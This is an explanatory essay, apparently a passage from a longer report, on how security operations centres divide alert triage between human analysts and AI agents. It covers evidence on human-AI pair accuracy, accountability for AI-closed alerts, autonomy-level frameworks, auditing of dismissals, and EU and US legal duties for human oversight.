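| Task | People alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

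The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The phishing analysts, like the people reading hotel reviews, were worse at the task than the AI. The analysts' F1 score was 0.53 alone, the AI's was 0.80, and the pair's was 0.77.

Most of those experiments used older, specialised AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, covering 420 papers. The results were much the same. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35). Leaving out experiments with unusual results shrinks the second effect to −0.20.

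AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the update, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so the update probably contains some errors. Because peer review takes time, few of the experiments can have used the strongest models of late 2026. Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured how the AI did alone. A SOC manager should ask whether human review improves on the AI's verdict before paying for it, and most of these experiments can't show that.

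The update suggests that human-AI pairs do better when the person and the AI handle different parts of a task, a pattern the 2024 analysis had too few experiments to confirm. Letting the AI close harmless emails without an analyst seeing them arguably divides the work this way. But the researchers warn that the experiments differ in many other ways, so they can't say that dividing the work caused the better results.

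In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) worked out when a person paired with a more accurate AI does better than the AI alone. If their shared answer stands whenever they agree, the person can change the result only by overruling the AI. Each overruling either corrects a mistake or makes one, so the pair is more accurate than the AI if and only if more than half of the overrulings are right. In the phishing trial, about 49% of the overrulings were right.

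They tested the idea on seven medical studies in which doctors gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. The last column of this table is calculated from their published counts.

| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Pair | Overrulings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gut bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
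| Bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

Doctors and AI together outperformed either alone in three studies, and in each of these the unaided doctors were slightly more accurate than the AI. Campagner and colleagues attribute the results of the other four to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. A simpler explanation may be that a stronger AI makes fewer mistakes, so anyone who overrules it is more likely to be wrong. All four of these studies also used a simulated AI, whose mistakes may not have resembled those of a real one.

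In a SOC, the threshold shouldn't be one half, because missed attacks and false alarms do different amounts of harm. If a missed attack does four times as much harm as a false alarm, an analyst needs to be right at least 80% of the time when overruling a "malicious" verdict, but only 20% of the time when overruling a "harmless" one. An analyst in doubt should therefore be much readier to reopen a case than to close one. All seven outright reversals that Banstola and colleagues recorded closed cases. In the phishing trial, overruling was right about 49% of the time for "malicious" verdicts and 17% for "harmless" ones, so neither kind met its threshold.

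People can correct an AI only if their mistakes differ from the AI's. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) argues that if two partners' errors overlap too much, no rule for combining their answers and confidence will beat the better partner alone. Its example is two radiologists who trained at the same hospital and learned the same habits. The paper's simple formula for how much overlap is too much holds only when both partners are little better than guessing, so a SOC can't use it to set a cut-off.

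People and AI can do better together when they make different errors. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups of people and AI models did better than either alone because their mistakes partly cancelled out. Outside diagnosis, *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) found that people who decided how much stock to order with a language model's help did about 10% better than the better of the two alone, averaged over three problems.

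Guo and colleagues also limit their result to combining answers that already exist. A conversation that turns up new information can do better, so the phishing trial probably underestimates analysts. Its participants didn't work at Microsoft, so they couldn't ask the employee who had reported an email whether the invoice was expected, or find out whether the company really used that supplier. They could only judge much the same material the AI had seen. A company could repeat the trial with its own analysts, let half of them make such checks, and measure how often each group was right when it overruled the AI.

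## Who should answer for the final classification?

Suppose the thief in the accountant's case planted the Lisbon conference in her calendar. The AI finds the entry and puts the probability of theft at 0.6%. The SOC's manager has allowed the AI to close any alert below 1%, so it closes this one and no one reviews it. Three weeks later, a supplier asks why it hasn't been paid, and the company discovers that the thief has been using her account to redirect payments.

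People who ask who was responsible may be asking who had the power to decide, who has a duty to explain the decision and answer for it, or who is legally liable.

| | Power to decide | Duty to explain and answer | Legal liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst on shift | None, since the alert never reached a person | Only for reporting problems they knew about | Very unlikely |
| Manager who set the 1% limit | Most of it | Why the limit was 1% | Possible, but uncommon |
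| Organisation | Chose the AI and the number of staff | To the supplier, customers and regulators | Usual |
| Vendor | Built the agent and can change it | How the agent works and where it fails | Mostly depends on the contract |

The manager decided this case and thousands of other alerts in advance by setting the limit. That isn't necessarily negligent, because any limit above zero lets some attacks through. But the manager should be able to show why the limit was 1%, including the assumed cost of a missed attack and the evidence that the AI's probabilities were accurate. With the illustrative costs used earlier, the limit should have been 0.25%, and an analyst would have seen the alert.

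The vendor may have more power than the manager realises. If it replaces the model behind its agent, the SOC will be using a product that the manager hasn't tested. A contract can require the vendor to give notice of such changes and allow time to repeat the tests.

The company will usually bear the loss from a missed attack. The new EU product liability directive covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim under it, for harms such as injury or damage to private property. The company still has to rely on its contract with the vendor. Senior managers are more exposed to liability than analysts. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires the management of companies in important sectors to approve and oversee security measures, and member states must make it possible to hold those managers liable. The best-known American cases against security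 executives, at Uber and SolarWinds, concerned what the executives disclosed, not a wrong verdict on an alert.

### Why have a named analyst decide?

One way to make responsibility clear is to require a named person to approve every verdict. Otherwise, the analyst can blame the manager, the manager can blame the vendor, and the vendor can cite the contract. Pareschi's *Analytic Abduction* (2026) calls the decision to act on a conclusion "an act with consequences that humans must own". A company can't discipline a language model, and a court can't question one under oath.

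A person who has to answer for a verdict may also check it more carefully. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), people did a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Those who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions were less likely to rely too much on the aid.

But the people in that experiment could check the aid against their instruments. An analyst with one minute per alert often can't check anything, so their signature may change who gets blamed without changing the verdict. Elish (2019) describes this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*. Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, a moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

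Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, although the automated system received that information. Operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators' actions did make the accident worse, but plant managers had chosen to keep the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and the control room's designers had not included the indicator the operators needed. An analyst who approves a dismissal because the AI never opened the badge records is in a similar position.

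It isn't always clear how much of the blame is unfair. Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The case resembles a moral crumple zone, but crash investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, and they also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers. Similarly, an analyst who approves 300 dismissals in an hour may be careless or may have an impossible workload, and the approval log looks the same either way.

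Blaming the analyst can also leave the cause of the error uncorrected. If the inquiry into the accountant's case ends with only a reprimand, the AI will keep relying on calendar entries that a thief can write. Other analysts may protect themselves by escalating everything, which moves the overload to their senior colleagues.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and makes a broader objection. He argues that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect of them, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. Green would make an agency justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. A private SOC can't hold a public review of its defences, but it could require someone outside the SOC to approve the evidence before the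 AI goes live.

### When a review is real

Defenders of human review can reply that these are reasons to improve the analyst's position, not to remove the analyst. For an approval to count as a decision, the analyst would need at least:

- enough time to open the records
- access to evidence the AI didn't select, and the ability to run new searches or phone the account's owner
- authority to overrule the AI without asking permission
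- training in the mistakes this AI tends to make
- news of how earlier cases turned out

The EU's AI Act contains a similar but vaguer list. Its *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires organisations to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It doesn't mention time, though one could argue that support includes it.

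Time will be the hardest condition for SOCs to meet. If six analysts each spend half of an eight-hour shift on reviews, at five minutes per alert, they can review 288 alerts a day, about 7% of the 4,330 that an average organisation receives in TechSpective's survey. A SOC with that capacity can review all its alerts only nominally, or choose a few to review properly. Nominal reviews are worse than they look because everyone believes that a person has checked the alerts.

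A SOC can also test whether a review is real by planting wrong verdicts and counting how many the analysts correct. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who saw the AI's verdict missed nearly half of the attacks it had wrongly called harmless. If a SOC's analysts do no better, the manager should answer for the dismissals those analysts approve much as if the AI had closed the cases alone.

### Levels of autonomy

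If people can review only some cases, someone has to choose which ones. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy, inspired by those for self-driving cars.

| Level | Autonomy score | What the AI may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 0 | Nothing, as analysts do everything by hand |
| 1 | 0.2–0.4 | Rank alerts and suggest actions |
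| 2 | 0.4–0.6 | Do routine work, but wait for approval before critical actions |
| 3 | 0.7–0.8 | Carry out defined tasks alone, with analysts supervising and handling exceptions |
| 4 | 0.9–1.0 | Run most operations, with analysts auditing and setting policy |

The levels apply to tasks, so the same AI could block known malicious addresses at Level 4 and only assist with an unfamiliar kind of attack. A formula gives the score for each task, with every quantity between 0 and 1:

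autonomy = 1 − (λ₁ × complexity + λ₂ × risk) × (1 − trust)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much complexity and risk matter. Trust is a weighted average of how well the AI explains itself, how well it has performed and how certain it is.

This formula fits the common-sense idea that an AI should earn its authority, but it has some odd results. When trust is 1, autonomy is also 1, however much damage a mistake could do. Better explanations can also raise autonomy even if the verdicts are no better. Suppose a task has a complexity of 0.8 and a risk of 1, both weights are 0.5, and the AI scores 0.6 for performance and 0.5 for certainty. If its explanations score 0.3, trust is 0.47 and autonomy is 0.52, which is Level 2. If only the explanation score improves, to 0.9, trust rises to 0.67 and autonomy to 0.70, which is Level 3, where the AI may act without approval. Since explanations can persuade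 people without improving their choices, a SOC would do better to base trust on measured errors.

Mohsin and colleagues also treat dismissal as fairly safe. At Level 2, the AI needs approval to isolate a critical server, but it may dismiss false positives automatically. People complain within minutes when a server is wrongly isolated, but a wrongly dismissed attack may cause no complaints for months. The framework keeps analysts involved with automatically dismissed alerts but doesn't specify how many they should check or how. It also leaves governance out of scope, so it sets how much the AI may do but not who answers for the result. A SOC could fill part of that gap by recording who approved each task's level and on what evidence.

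### A threshold for committing

Pareschi's proposal concerns individual cases. The AI scores competing explanations from 0 to 1 and may commit to one only if it passes two tests:

score ≥ τ

score − score of each incompatible rival ≥ δ

The threshold τ is the minimum score an explanation needs, and δ is the lead it needs over the alternatives. Both rise with the stakes. Pareschi wants the organisation's leaders to set them, because they depend on a judgement about how serious a mistake would be. Even after an explanation passes both tests, a person decides whether to act on it.

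In one worked example, an intruder enters a company through a supplier's software update, waits about 90 days, steals passwords and hides the theft of data among routine backups. The possible explanations are a criminal gang (scored 0.832), a patient foreign intelligence service (0.812) and an intelligence service posing as criminals (0.799). All three scores exceed the threshold τ of 0.75, but the top score leads by only 0.02, less than the required margin δ of 0.10. The system therefore suspends its verdict and lists the evidence that would distinguish the explanations, such as whether the intruder tries to make money from the access.

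Suspending the verdict would have helped the accountant. "Travelling" and "stolen password" both fit the evidence, so the AI would have left the case open and requested a record that the thief couldn't have planted. In another example, about a disease outbreak, Pareschi suggests that while officials wait, they take the measures that make sense under every explanation. The SOC could likewise make whoever is using the account prove their identity again, which may lock out a thief and would only slightly inconvenience a traveller.

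However, Pareschi's scores aren't probabilities. They measure how closely descriptions of the explanation match descriptions of the evidence, adjusted for how well the parts of the explanation fit together, and they don't account for how rare theft is. In a SOC where most alerts have an innocent explanation, a rule like this could suspend many cases that analysts would settle by checking the base rate. Pareschi acknowledges that an attacker could also create ambiguity on purpose to keep a case open. And if the language model leaves out the true explanation, that explanation can't cause the system to suspend its verdict.

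### Should a dismissal need stronger evidence?

Pareschi's rule treats all conclusions alike, but there are good reasons to make dismissal harder than escalation. A dismissal usually ends the search, and it is the outcome attackers want, whereas hardly anyone tries to make an innocent login look like theft. Yet most of the methods Tsegai and colleagues tested found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating it.

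A stricter rule for dismissal could require an innocent explanation backed by at least one record that the suspected thief couldn't have changed. A call to the accountant on a known number would meet this requirement, but the calendar entry would not. The rule is easier to audit than a probability because a reviewer can check whether the record exists.

The rule creates more work for analysts. If it kept open an extra 5% of 4,330 daily alerts, they would have about 217 more cases a day, or 18 hours of work at five minutes each. Under that pressure, they may start to accept weak explanations to clear the queue.

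Escalation can also hurt people. An investigation for data theft can damage an employee's career even if investigators find nothing, and a bank may freeze an account that a customer needs to pay rent. So the evidence needed should depend on what happens next. Continuing to look requires little evidence either way, but closing the case should require good evidence of innocence, and acting against a person, good evidence of guilt. An AI that has neither should keep searching or pass the case on.

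### Auditing dismissed cases

The manager who sets the limit can answer for it only if they know how often the dismissals are wrong. As the phishing trial showed, reviewers should check a random sample of dismissals, mixed with some known attacks, without seeing the AI's verdict. They should also investigate each case without relying on the records the AI retrieved.

A purely random sample contains few of the cases that could do the most harm. The SOC can sample those cases more heavily if it corrects for the oversampling afterwards. For example, the AI might close 100,000 alerts in a month, 5,000 of which involve administrators' accounts. Reviewers could check 500 of those 5,000 and 500 of the other 95,000.

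| | Alerts closed | Checked | Attacks found | Estimated attacks among all closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | 5,000 | 500 | 2 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 95,000 | 500 | 1 | 190 |

The estimate is 210 missed attacks, or 0.21% of the closed alerts. Dividing three by 1,000 would give 0.3%, which is too high because administrators make up half of the sample but only 5% of the alerts.

The corrected estimate is still rough. If analysts find one attack in 500 checks, the true number among ordinary accounts could be from about five to more than 1,000. At 15 minutes per check, the audit would take about 31 eight-hour shifts. A SOC can narrow the range by combining results from several months, if neither the AI nor the attacks have changed much.

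Such an audit measures how well the limit works, but it will rarely catch a particular thief. The accountant's alert had a one in 190 chance of being in the sample. When the company discovers the theft, it should therefore search the other closed alerts for the same phone, the same address, or calendar entries added after a suspicious login. This search may find more victims of the same mistake, but it can't estimate the overall error rate because it looks for only one kind of error.

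Both kinds of check require old records. Mohsin and colleagues cite an IBM figure of 204 days for the average time to identify a breach, so a SOC that deletes its logs after six months may lose the evidence before it discovers the attack. The manager who chose the limit and the vendor that sells the agent both have reasons to want a low number from the audit, so someone else should draw the sample. That person and the manager should agree beforehand what result would suspend automatic closure.

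### When European law requires a person

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

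Dismissing the alert about the accountant probably falls outside Article 22, even though it harmed her, because the AI decided only that no action was needed. Locking her account for a morning probably falls outside it too. Firing an employee or closing a customer's bank account because an AI suspects fraud could well fall within it. Article 22 is therefore much more useful to people whom an AI wrongly accuses than to victims of attacks it misses.

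An organisation can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having someone approve the result. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender her score. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a company that sells fraud scores to banks might itself be making the decision.

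The court didn't define "strongly" with a number. If reviewers almost never depart from a score, they may be copying it, or the score may be very good. Records of what they checked, and of cases where new evidence changed the outcome, would help show that they made the decisions themselves. The Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, so organisations should check the current wording before relying on it.

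The AI Act is more specific about oversight, but the relevant rules don't apply yet. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to over-reliance, interpret their output, overrule them and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose suitable overseers, monitor the systems and keep their logs for at least six months.

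*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles without changing their wording. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Vendors often replace the language models in their agents, and it is uncertain whether this would count as a significant change.

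Most SOC work will probably never come under these articles. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) aren't binding, but together with the Act they suggest roughly the following:

| Use of AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Triage in an ordinary SOC | Generally not |
| Protecting the computers that run a power grid | Not if the system is solely for cybersecurity |
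| Monitoring employees' behaviour, or helping decide whom to fire | Generally yes |
| Detecting fraud in applications for credit | No, because of a specific exception |
| Assessing risk or setting prices for life and health insurance | Yes, with no matching exception for fraud detection |
| Assessing the reliability of evidence for the police | Generally yes |

The law firm Cuatrecasas notes the cybersecurity exclusion in the draft guidelines, and Modulos, which sells compliance software, points out the difference between credit and insurance. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the draft classifies a system by its intended purpose, whether or not a person is involved, so having an analyst approve each verdict doesn't change the category. Secure Privacy (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

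A SOC is most likely to end up with a high-risk system through insider investigations. Suppose a company buys an agent to investigate suspicious logins, then starts using it to judge whether employees are trustworthy. This change of purpose may give the company the legal duties of the system's provider. Under the amended Act, the original vendor must then tell the company about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails. The vendor is exempt if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, so many vendors will presumably add this restriction to their terms.

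Any organisation that uses AI, including an ordinary SOC, must already take measures to help its staff understand the technology, though the 2026 amendments make clear that the organisation needn't guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### Who must report suspicious activity in the United States

American law requires a bank to file a suspicious activity report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction involves certain kinds of wrongdoing. A bank may have had reason to suspect even if its AI dismissed the alert and no employee ever saw it. The duty stays with the bank even if it bought the AI from a vendor.

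Individuals can also be liable. In 2014 FinCEN imposed a $1 million penalty on Thomas Haider, the former chief compliance officer of the money transfer company MoneyGram, partly over suspicious activity that the company hadn't reported. Haider settled in 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money transfer companies. He ran the compliance programme, so the case is a warning to the manager who sets the limit more than to the analyst on shift.

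The law also makes reporting safer than not reporting. It protects banks and their employees from civil lawsuits over the reports they file, while failing to file one can bring a penalty. This encourages banks to file when in doubt, which may overwhelm investigators with weak reports. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks that they don't need to document a decision not to file. That saves a lot of paperwork, but a bank that lets an AI close alerts should keep those records anyway, because without them nobody can audit what the AI dismissed.
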